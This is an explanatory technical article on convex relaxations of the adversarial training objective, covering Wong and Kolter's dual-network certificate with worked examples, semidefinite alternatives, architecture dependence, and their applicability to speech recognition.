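# Convex relaxations of the adversarial training objective, their dependence on network architecture, and their use in speech recognition

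## What does it mean to prove that a network resists small changes to its input?

A convex relaxation of the adversarial training objective is a method for training a neural network so that one can prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. The method replaces the set of outputs the network can give on slightly altered inputs with a larger set that contains it and has a simpler shape. If every output in the larger set is correct, so is every output the network can give on those inputs. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, made this check efficient enough to run during training and tested it on small images and motion-sensor readings. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, considered the method for speech but decided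 not to use it.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong output. Wong and Kolter trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. When an attack shifted each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, which still leaves the digits easy for a person to read, the network's error rate rose to 81.68%.

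To prove anything about such attacks, one first has to fix how much the attacker may change. Write the input as a list of numbers x. The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length, and the perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ in some norm, that is, some measure of length. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring signs. A budget of ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel at once, but none by more than 0.1.
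- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The attacker can spend an ℓ2 budget on a few entries or spread it thinly over all of them.

A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is specified, especially for long inputs. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Shifting every sample by 0.1 in one second of audio, at 16,000 samples per second, produces one with an ℓ2 norm of about 12.6.

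Either norm only roughly measures whether a person would notice a change. A proof about the ℓ∞ ball covers only changes within that ball. Wong and Kolter concede that this leaves out rotated images and the specially made glasses that other researchers used to fool a face recognition system.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make a loss L small on average over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the output f(x; θ) gets further from the correct label y. Robust training makes a stiffer demand:

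minimize over θ: Σᵢ max { L( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

For each example xᵢ, the inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss the most, and the outer minimization chooses weights that keep the loss small under these perturbations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this objective to describe attacks and defenses together, with the inner problem as the attacker's and the outer problem as the defender's. Most earlier work was a partial attempt to solve one of the two.

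The inner problem is hard because the loss, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and no efficient method is sure to find the highest. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), climbs from a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations. At each step, it computes which direction of change in each input value would raise the loss, moves a small distance that way, and goes back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the ball. After some dozens of steps, it outputs the perturbation it has reached. Adversarial training runs this attack on each training example and then trains the network on the results.

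### Attacks and certificates

The loss at any perturbation PGD returns is at most the true maximum, so the attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and adversarial training reduces that bound. A low value may mean that the network is robust, or that the attack failed to find the worst perturbation.

There is decent evidence that PGD finds a loss close to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small color photographs) and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher loss could still exist. That caution was sensible given the field's record. Wong and Kolter recall that attackers broke many of the defenses at one major conference before its reviewers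 had finished reading the papers.

A proof has to come from the other side, with a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball:

loss at the perturbation an attack finds ≤ true maximum ≤ bound from a relaxation

If the bound on the right-hand side of the chain is low enough, it proves that no change to the input within the allowed range can cause a wrong answer, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certified training minimizes this bound, while adversarial training minimizes the left-hand side of the chain.

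Suppose a network gives two scores, one for the correct class and one for a rival, and we plot each pair of scores as a point. The decision boundary is the diagonal, where the scores are equal. If we plot the scores for every allowed perturbation of one image, the points fill a region called the true reachable set. The inputs form a box, but the network bends and folds it, so the region has dents and corners. We can then draw a convex shape, one with no dents, around this region.

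An attack tests points in the dented region one at a time, searching for one across the diagonal. A relaxation tests whether the whole convex shape lies on the correct side. If it does, so does the dented region inside it, and the image is certified. If the convex shape crosses the diagonal, either the dented region crosses too and a real adversarial example exists, or only the added margin crosses and the network is safe but this has not been proved. The relaxation alone cannot distinguish these cases. The convex shape is useful because its furthest point in a given direction is easy to compute, while that of the dented region is not.

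Researchers can measure how far off each side is for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact worst case for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained with Wong and Kolter's method for a different maximum ℓ∞ perturbation.

| Budget ε | Error with no attack | Error PGD achieves | True worst-case error | Certified error from the relaxation |
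|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Certified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that lack a certificate. At ε = 0.1, both PGD and the relaxation estimate the error under attack well. Out of 10,000 test images, PGD missed 27 that an attacker could have exploited, and the relaxation failed to certify 144 that were safe. At ε = 0.4, those figures are 976 and 1,351. Missing an attack is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a network look safer than it is, by almost ten percentage points at ε = 0.4. The relaxation errs toward pessimism.

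### Why not compute the worst case exactly?

Training on the exact worst case is difficult because computing it can take too long. Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to find, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines arithmetic with a logical search through cases. They ran it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

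Tjeng and colleagues got much further with integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. They sped up the solver by giving a 0-or-1 variable only to ReLUs that some allowed perturbation might switch on or off. In the ε = 0.1 network above, only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs needed one for a typical image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image, or roughly ten hours for the test set on eight processors.

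Ten hours is acceptable for checking a finished network, but training would take far longer. Wong and Kolter's MNIST run made 100 passes over 60,000 training images, so the inner maximization arose six million times. Solving it exactly at 3.5 seconds per image would take about eight months on the same eight processors, whereas the relaxation took five hours on one graphics card. The eight-month estimate is optimistic because the 3.5-second timing comes from a network that certified training had already made easy to verify. An adversarially trained network of the same design averaged 136 seconds per image. The integer program also requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which rules out smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

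Solvers have improved since, largely by incorporating relaxations. The best ones now use branch and bound. They compute a relaxed bound and, if it is inconclusive, split the problem, for instance into one case with a given ReLU on and another with it off, then relax each case again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided across six image classifiers that had been through certified training. On one network, 14.33% of cases were undecided. They call complete verification a major computational bottleneck for further progress, even when it is used only to check networks after training. Solving such a problem at every training step remains infeasible.

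### Speech recognition, and the case against relaxation

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system turns an audio recording into text. The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Typically the system cuts it into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency, producing a table of spectral features. A large network called the encoder turns these features into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder turns the vectors into text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes three main decoding schemes. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels every frame with a character or a blank, then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". An attention decoder generates the text piece by piece, using both the encoder's vectors and the text generated so far. A transducer combines the encoder's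 output with a small network that tracks the text already produced. Many older encoders were recurrent, meaning they processed the frames in order and carried information from each frame to the next. More recent ones are often Transformers, which process all the frames together.

The attacker's problem carries over with little change. Olivier and Raj describe attacks that merely garble a transcription and others that force a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as a command to open a malicious website. They measure the perturbation against the loudness of the recording, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

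SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the ℓ2 length of the recording, and higher values mean quieter noise. One estimate is that a listener would struggle to hear noise above 20 to 25 decibels. Noise at 27 decibels was enough to make an undefended DeepSpeech2, a widely studied recognizer, output a chosen sentence.

Olivier and Raj then explain why the defenses that had held up on classification tasks are difficult to use on speech. Adversarial training is slow because strong attacks on speech take a long time to compute. Randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers, is difficult because the number of possible transcriptions is enormous, though they consider it the most promising option and build their own defense on it. They call convex relaxation "heavily architecture-dependent" and add that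 recurrent networks and different activations make it hard to adapt to ASR.

Olivier and Raj make this argument in one sentence of their introduction. They cite no source for the two obstacles and do not test them, since their experiments all concern smoothing. The sentence fairly describes what Wong and Kolter had published, because the 2018 derivation covers only feedforward ReLU networks, but it is much less secure as a judgment on relaxation in general. Olivier and Raj do not say which activations they mean, although the sigmoid and tanh functions inside recurrent networks are the obvious candidates. The objection about recurrence does not apply to one of the two recognizers in their experiments, which is a Transformer. When they discuss smoothing, the difficulty they stress most is that a recognizer outputs a whole sentence, while a classifier picks from a short list of labels. They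 do not mention this difficulty in their case against relaxation.

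## How does the Wong and Kolter method prove robustness and train for it?

For a feedforward ReLU network and a single input, Wong and Kolter (2018) compute a lower bound on the correct class's margin under any attack within the budget. The computation is much like the backward pass that ordinary training uses to find gradients. Because the bound is a function of the network's weights, gradient descent can raise it, so the method can be used to train networks as well as check them.

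### The smallest margin an attacker can reach

A feedforward ReLU network alternates between two operations. Let z₁ stand for the perturbed input x + δ. Layer i multiplies by a weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a bias vector bᵢ, and the ReLU then sets every negative result to zero:

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ

zᵢ₊₁ = max(ẑᵢ₊₁, 0)

The hat marks a pre-activation, the value that enters a ReLU. The final vector ẑₖ has no ReLU after it and holds the class scores.

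The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. Wong and Kolter write it as cᵀẑₖ, where the vector c has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. The attacker looks for the perturbation that minimizes this margin. If the smallest reachable margin is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of this minimization. Without them it would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle well.

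### The triangle relaxation

Suppose we know that a neuron's pre-activation ẑ stays between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u under every allowed perturbation. If ℓ is at least zero, the ReLU is always on and its output z equals ẑ. If u is at most zero, the ReLU is always off and z = 0, so in both cases it is already linear.

A neuron with ℓ < 0 < u is unstable, because some allowed perturbation might switch it on or off. Its graph is a bent line that runs flat from (ℓ, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the filled triangle between those three points:

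z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

−uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ

The first two inequalities keep z on or above the ReLU's graph. Solving the third for z gives z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which keeps z on or below the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three inequalities define a triangle. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between ℓ and u, so no convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter. The triangle's area is −uℓ/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. Much of the method is devoted to finding good values of ℓ and u.

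Ehlers had already used the triangle, a linear relaxation, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) to help an exact solver, which still had to search through patterns of on and off ReLUs. Wong and Kolter use the relaxation without that search.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. The program's minimum is at most the true minimum, so a positive value proves that no allowed perturbation can make the network choose that rival class.

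### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which is the margin itself. The input is x = (1, 0), and the attacker may move each entry by up to ε = 0.5. The hidden pre-activations are

p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

The margin is P − Q + 1, where P = max(p, 0) and Q = max(q, 0). With no attack, p = 1 and q = 0.5, so the margin is 1.5.

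The method first bounds each pre-activation. Both neurons have two input weights of size 1, so the attacker can shift each pre-activation by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. That puts p in [0, 2] and q in [−0.5, 1.5]. The first neuron is always on, so P = p, but the second is unstable.

This network is small enough to find the true worst case by checking the second neuron's two states. When the neuron is on, the margin is p − q + 1 = 2x₂ + 1.5, which falls to 0.5 at x₂ = −0.5. When it is off, the margin is p + 1, which is at least 1. The true worst margin is therefore 0.5, which is positive, so the network is safe.

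The crudest way to prove this is interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It combines the smallest P, 0, with the largest Q, 1.5, giving 0 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which is negative and so proves nothing. These two extremes cannot occur together, since P = 0 requires x₁ = 0.5 and Q = 1.5 requires x₁ = 1.5, but the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same input.

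The triangle does better. Its top edge for the second neuron is

Q ≤ 1.5(q + 0.5)/2 = 0.75q + 0.375

and substituting this into the margin gives

P − Q + 1 ≥ p − 0.75q + 0.625 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1

At x = (1, 0) the right-hand side equals 1.25. The attacker can lower it by at most 0.5 × (0.25 + 1.75) = 1, so the margin is at least 0.25, which certifies that the network is robust at this input. Most of the dependence on x₁ cancels in this calculation, which cannot happen with interval bounds.

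The relaxed minimum falls at the input (0.5, −0.5), where q = 0.5. In the real network Q = 0.5 there, but the triangle allows Q = 0.75. This 0.25 difference is the whole gap between the proved margin and the true one.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives its bound entirely by this kind of substitution, with one line above each unstable ReLU and a parallel line below it. Wong and Kolter reached the same procedure through linear programming theory.

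### Why any dual solution gives a valid bound

Solving the linear program directly is slow. Each MNIST image needs one linear program for each of the nine incorrect classes, so the six million inner maximizations in the MNIST run would require 54 million linear programs, each with thousands of variables. Wong and Kolter avoid solving any of them by using the dual problem.

Every linear program that minimizes something has a companion, its dual, that maximizes something else. To build it, write each constraint so that some expression must be at most zero. Choose a nonnegative weight for each constraint, multiply the expression by its weight, and add the result to the objective. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the added amount is zero or negative. The minimum of the new objective therefore cannot exceed the minimum of the original program, even if we now drop the constraints. (Equality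 constraints work the same way, with weights of either sign.)

The dual problem is to find the weights that give the highest such minimum. Any allowed weights give a valid bound, though a poor choice makes it loose. Wong and Kolter can therefore use a formula to choose reasonable weights instead of solving the optimization problem.

### The dual network

In this problem, the dual has an unusually convenient form. Once a few free variables α are set, all the other weights follow from a single pass backward through the network, which Wong and Kolter call the dual network. It starts at the output with νₖ = −c and moves toward the input:

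ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁

At each hidden neuron j, the ReLU's place is taken by one of three rules:

- If the neuron is always off, νᵢⱼ = 0.
- If it is always on, νᵢⱼ = ν̂ᵢⱼ.
- If it is unstable, νᵢⱼ = (uᵢⱼ/(uᵢⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ))·max(ν̂ᵢⱼ, 0) + αᵢⱼ·min(ν̂ᵢⱼ, 0), with αᵢⱼ anywhere between 0 and 1.

Backpropagation uses the same transposed weight matrices and also multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, but here an unstable neuron passes on a fraction of the signal.

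The two halves of the third rule correspond to the edges of the triangle. When ν̂ᵢⱼ is positive, a larger neuron output lowers the margin, so the bound has to use the triangle's top edge, whose slope is u/(u − ℓ). When ν̂ᵢⱼ is negative, a larger output raises the margin, so the bound needs a lower bound on the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 provides one, and αᵢⱼ is that slope. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the dual network gives exactly the same bound as substitution with these two lines.

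The guaranteed margin is then

J(x, ν) = −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓᵢⱼ·max(νᵢⱼ, 0)

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. Each term has a plain meaning:

- −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ collects the contribution of the biases.
- −xᵀν̂₁ is the contribution of the unperturbed input. The vector −ν̂₁ holds the slopes of a linear function that lies below the margin, like 0.25 and 1.75 in the example.
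- −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the most an ℓ∞ attacker can take away, by moving every input entry by ε in the harmful direction. The norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm replaces it.
- Σ ℓᵢⱼ·max(νᵢⱼ, 0) is never positive, because ℓᵢⱼ is negative for an unstable neuron. It is the price of using the top edges, which sit above zero where the pre-activation is zero.

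For the small network, the biases are b₁ = (0, −0.5) and b₂ = 1. The output is already the margin, so c = 1 and the backward pass runs as follows:

ν₃ = −1

ν̂₂ = (−1, 1)

ν₂ = (−1, 0.75)

ν̂₁ = (−1 + 0.75, −1 − 0.75) = (−0.25, −1.75)

The first hidden neuron is always on and keeps its value, while the second has its value multiplied by 1.5/2 = 0.75. The biases contribute 0.375 + 1 = 1.375 and the input contributes 0.25. The attacker removes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the relaxation costs 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375:

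J = 1.375 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.375 = 0.25

This agrees with the substitution.

α did not appear in the example because the only unstable neuron lowers the margin. If the margin were Q − P + 2 instead, that neuron would raise it, and the same calculation would give J = α/2. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower bound on the true worst margin, which is again 0.5. The bound is exact at α = 1 and falls to zero at α = 0.

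Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the top edge, for every unstable neuron instead of searching for the best α. In the modified example, this gives α = 0.75 and a proved margin of 0.375, a quarter less than the true margin. However, each unstable neuron then multiplies its signal by the same fraction whether the signal is positive or negative, so the dual network becomes a plain product of matrices. Computing the bounds ℓ and u therefore takes much less work.

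### Computing the bounds layer by layer

The triangles require ℓ and u for every hidden neuron. For the first hidden layer they are exact and cost almost nothing:

W₁x + b₁ ± ε × (the sum of the absolute weights in each row of W₁)

For a neuron in a deeper layer, Wong and Kolter treat the network up to that neuron as a smaller network whose output is the neuron's pre-activation. Applying J to this smaller network gives a lower bound on the pre-activation, and applying it to the negative of the pre-activation gives an upper bound. With the fixed choice of α, the second calculation is the first with its signs reversed, so one pass computes both bounds. The algorithm also stores the matrix products from earlier layers and extends them by one factor at each layer instead of starting again.

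The bounds are sound by induction. Correct bounds on the first hidden layer give correct triangles there, which give correct bounds on the second layer, and so on to the output. Salman and colleagues point out that looseness builds up in the same way, because a wide interval in an early layer produces larger triangles, which widen the intervals in every later layer.

This step takes most of the computation. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 3,136, 1,568 and 100 ReLUs. The simple formula handles the first layer, but each of the other 1,668 ReLUs needs the equivalent of its own backward pass, for every image at every training step. The class scores add only a handful of passes. In a later paper, Wong, Kolter and two coauthors used random projections to estimate these quantities with far fewer passes.

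### Training on the bound

To train on the bound, one needs a loss. For an input with correct label y, the dual network supplies a guaranteed margin Jⱼ over each rival j. Wong and Kolter build an artificial list of scores, with 0 for the correct class and −Jⱼ for each rival, and feed it to the usual loss function. Their Theorem 2 states that the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

max { L(f(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ≤ L(−J, y)

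The proof relies on two properties of the loss. First, adding the same number to every class's score does not change the loss, so we can shift the correct class's score to zero. Second, raising an incorrect class's score never lowers the loss, so replacing each incorrect class's score with an upper bound cannot lower it either. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, has both properties.

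With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For the small network, this loss is 0.20 with no attack and 0.47 at the true worst case. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.58 on the worst-case loss, while the looser interval bounds give 0.97. With more than two classes, the bound can also be loose because the theorem takes the worst perturbation for each rival class separately, and one perturbation may not achieve all of these worst cases at once.

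Certified training replaces the ordinary loss with this bound and otherwise proceeds as usual. The pre-activation bounds also depend on the weights, so the gradient passes through them too. Besides increasing the clean margin, an optimizer can raise J by making the output less sensitive to the input or by moving pre-activations away from zero so that fewer neurons are unstable.

Networks trained this way show clear signs of the second. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1 and counted the ReLUs that their solver could prove stable for a typical image. The adversarially trained network had 546 possibly unstable ReLUs out of 4,804, and 875 that were always off. Wong and Kolter's network had 121 possibly unstable ReLUs and 3,130 that were always off. Switching off two thirds of the neurons around each image makes the network easy to analyze but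 probably limits what it can represent.

### Detecting attacks without knowing the label

Certifying that a prediction is correct requires the true label, which a network in use does not have. For unlabeled inputs, Wong and Kolter give a weaker guarantee that the prediction is the same everywhere within ε of the received input. Their method runs the dual network with the class that the network itself predicts. The guarantee holds if every margin is positive; otherwise, the method flags the input.

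This check flags every successful attack within the budget. Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′, which is within ε of x, and the network gives the two images different labels. The region within ε of x′ then contains x, which has a different label, so x′ cannot be certified and the check flags it.

The check raises some false alarms because it also flags harmless inputs that lack a certificate. Based on the error rates Wong and Kolter report for MNIST, it would flag between 4.0% and 5.8% of the unmodified test images. The network may still misclassify an unflagged input, since it can give the same wrong label to the original image and to the inputs around it.

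### What Wong and Kolter achieved in 2018

Wong and Kolter trained an ordinary network and a certified one on each of four datasets. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has small grayscale images of clothing; HAR, which has readings from a phone's motion sensors labeled by the wearer's activity; and SVHN, which has color photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
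|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
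| SVHN | 0.01 | Certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The SVHN bound is uncertain. The table in the paper gives 40.67%, but the text gives 42.09%.

The MNIST result was the most impressive of the four. Certified training raised clean error by less than one percentage point, and the network's error was provably at most 5.82% under any attack at ε = 0.1. The other three results are weaker. On Fashion-MNIST, certified training more than doubled the clean error. On SVHN, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of only about 2.5 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and the bound still left about two fifths of the test images without a guarantee.

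The gap between the last two columns is the most that looseness in the proof can add to the certified error. For the certified HAR network, the gap is 0.38 percentage points, so nearly all of the 21.90% is real vulnerability, and reducing it much would require a better network rather than a tighter bound. These results are from 2018, and later training methods lowered the MNIST bound further.

Wong and Kolter report that their method took five hours to train on MNIST, two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. Their largest network has a few thousand hidden neurons, which was small even in 2018.

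### The bound works mainly on networks trained for it

The 100% entries in the table are weak evidence that the relaxation fails completely on ordinary networks, because PGD fools the ordinary MNIST network on 81.68% of images, and no valid upper bound on its error could be lower than that. A better test would use a network that resists attacks but was trained without the relaxation.

The bound does reasonably well in a toy case. Locus Lab (2019), Wong and Kolter's research group, trained an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons to separate 12 points in the plane, then solved the linear program for each point. This certified eight of the points as robust. Three of the other four were so close to the decision boundary that a real attack would succeed. The fourth was visibly safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. Locus Lab concede that the relaxation, used directly, is far too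 loose to be useful on typical networks trained on real data.

Salman and colleagues measured this on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They compared Wong and Kolter's bound with PGD and with an exact solver that ran for up to an hour per problem. When the solver ran out of time on some images, the true error is known only as a range.

| How the network was trained | Budget ε | PGD error | True worst-case error | Wong and Kolter's bound |
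|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial training | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's training | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 18.32% |

PGD attacks succeed about equally often against the last two networks, but the bound is four times higher for the adversarially trained one. Even if that network's true error is at the top of the range, more than half of its 71.34% bound is due to the looseness of the relaxation. For the network trained with the relaxation, the bound exceeds the true error by less than four percentage points.

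The network and the bound can fit each other very closely. When Tjeng and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation budget for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, the number of possibly unstable ReLUs jumped just after the budget passed 0.102, slightly above the 0.1 used in training. The other two networks they examined had no such jump.

In practice, the method is therefore of little use for certifying an accurate network that already exists. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to train the network for it from the start, which takes more computation and results in higher error on clean inputs. The same would apply to a speech recognizer.

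### A semidefinite alternative from the same months

At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed another trainable certificate in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks. It differs from the triangle method in what it relaxes.

Let f be a rival's score minus the correct class's score, so that the attacker wants f to be positive. Moving from x to any point in the ℓ∞ ball can raise f by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient anywhere in the ball:

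f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

With one hidden layer, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s. Here W holds the first layer's weights, v holds the difference between the two classes' output weights, and s lists the slope of each activation at the current input. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. The ℓ1 norm is also a maximum, over a vector t with entries between −1 and 1, so the quantity to bound is

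max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s

The objective multiplies unknowns by each other, which makes the problem nonconvex. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them, and they adapt MAXCUT's well-known convex relaxation. They collect the unknowns into one vector y and form the matrix P = yyᵀ of all their pairwise products, which makes the objective linear in P. They then drop the requirement that P come from a single vector and require only that it be positive semidefinite with diagonal entries of at most 1. These conditions are convex and every original P satisfies them, so the maximum of the resulting semidefinite program is an upper bound on the original maximum.

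On the small network from earlier, this certificate proves a margin of 1.5 − 0.5(1 + √2), or about 0.29, which is slightly better than the triangle bound's 0.25, but neither bound is always tighter.

The semidefinite program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution per pair of classes works for every input, whereas Wong and Kolter's bound must be recomputed for each image. A standard solver took about ten minutes per pair and eight hours for a whole MNIST network. For training, Raghunathan and colleagues also use the dual, where any choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound. They adjust those variables and the weights together by gradient descent, and the most computationally demanding operation in each step is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

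Their network had 500 hidden neurons, a clean error of 4.2% on MNIST and a certified error of 35% at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same design trained with their own method, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Trained with | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite certificate | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 22% | 93% | 26% |

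Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other, although both networks resist PGD fairly well. Networks therefore need to be trained for the semidefinite bound as well as for the triangle relaxation. The semidefinite network has the lower PGD error but the higher certified error, so the network that is harder to attack does not always have the better certificate. Tjeng and colleagues later found adversarial examples against the semidefinite network for 14.36% of test images and certified all but 30.81%, so the 35% bound was at least somewhat pessimistic.

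In 2018 the two methods were roughly comparable on networks with one hidden layer, but Wong and Kolter's bound extended to deeper convolutional networks, which is how they reached 5.82%. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) removed the other method's depth limit with a new relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. The new relaxation and Wong and Kolter's triangle are both specific to the ReLU, while the original two-layer certificate works for any activation with a slope between 0 and 1, including the sigmoid.

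## In what ways does the method depend on the network's architecture?

Convex relaxation depends on the network's architecture in at least three ways. It needs a sound relaxation for every operation in the network. The computation it requires grows with the number of inputs and neurons. Its bounds get looser as errors pass from layer to layer, so a computation can finish without proving anything. Olivier and Raj called the method "heavily architecture-dependent" but did not say which kind of dependence they meant.

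A missing rule only has to be derived once, and then everyone can use it. Better algorithms and more hardware reduce computing time. Looseness is harder to fix, because reducing it usually means training the network differently, which tends to make the network less accurate.

### A rule for every operation

Wong and Kolter's original derivation covers networks that strictly alternate between linear layers and ReLUs. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, removed that restriction. In their version, each layer can depend on all the layers before it:

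zᵢ = fᵢ₁(z₁) + fᵢ₂(z₂) + … + fᵢ,ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)

This covers skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers and add it back in further on.

The backward pass then becomes a chain of "dual layers", one for each operation. Take an operation f with input z, and suppose the backward pass has reached its output with a vector ν_out. The dual layer has to supply a new vector ν_in and a number h such that, for every z the operation might receive,

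ν_outᵀf(z) ≤ ν_inᵀz + h

The smallest valid h is the maximum of ν_outᵀf(z) − ν_inᵀz over z, known as a Fenchel conjugate. Any upper bound on that maximum is also valid, though a loose one weakens the final result.

The pass starts at the output with ν = −c, where the margin equals −νᵀz. Each use of the inequality moves the bound one operation closer to the input and subtracts that operation's h. At the input, this gives

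margin ≥ −ν₁ᵀx − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − (the sum of all the h's)

This is the earlier formula for J, with the bias terms and the terms from the triangle relaxations collected in the h's. For linear layers and ReLUs, the dual layers are the steps of Wong and Kolter's dual network with their fixed choice of α. For a linear layer, h = bᵀν_out and the inequality holds with equality. Each unstable ReLU adds −ℓ·max(ν_in, 0) to h.

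A residual block, f(z) = z + F(z), needs a new rule. The dual layers of F turn ν_out into a vector ν_F, which is added to ν_out to give ν_in = ν_out + ν_F. The skip connection remains in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction.

The addition in the residual rule lets the two paths cancel. Suppose F(z) = −0.5z and z lies between −1 and 1. Interval bounds treat the paths as unrelated and give a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the block's output. The dual network first adds the slopes 1 and −0.5, which gives the true range of −0.5 to 0.5.

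Each dual layer can be constructed without reference to the structure of the rest of the network, so a program can build the dual of a whole network one operation at a time. Wong and colleagues call the construction "completely independent of the overall network architecture". They compare it to automatic differentiation, in which software computes gradients from a stored rule for each operation.

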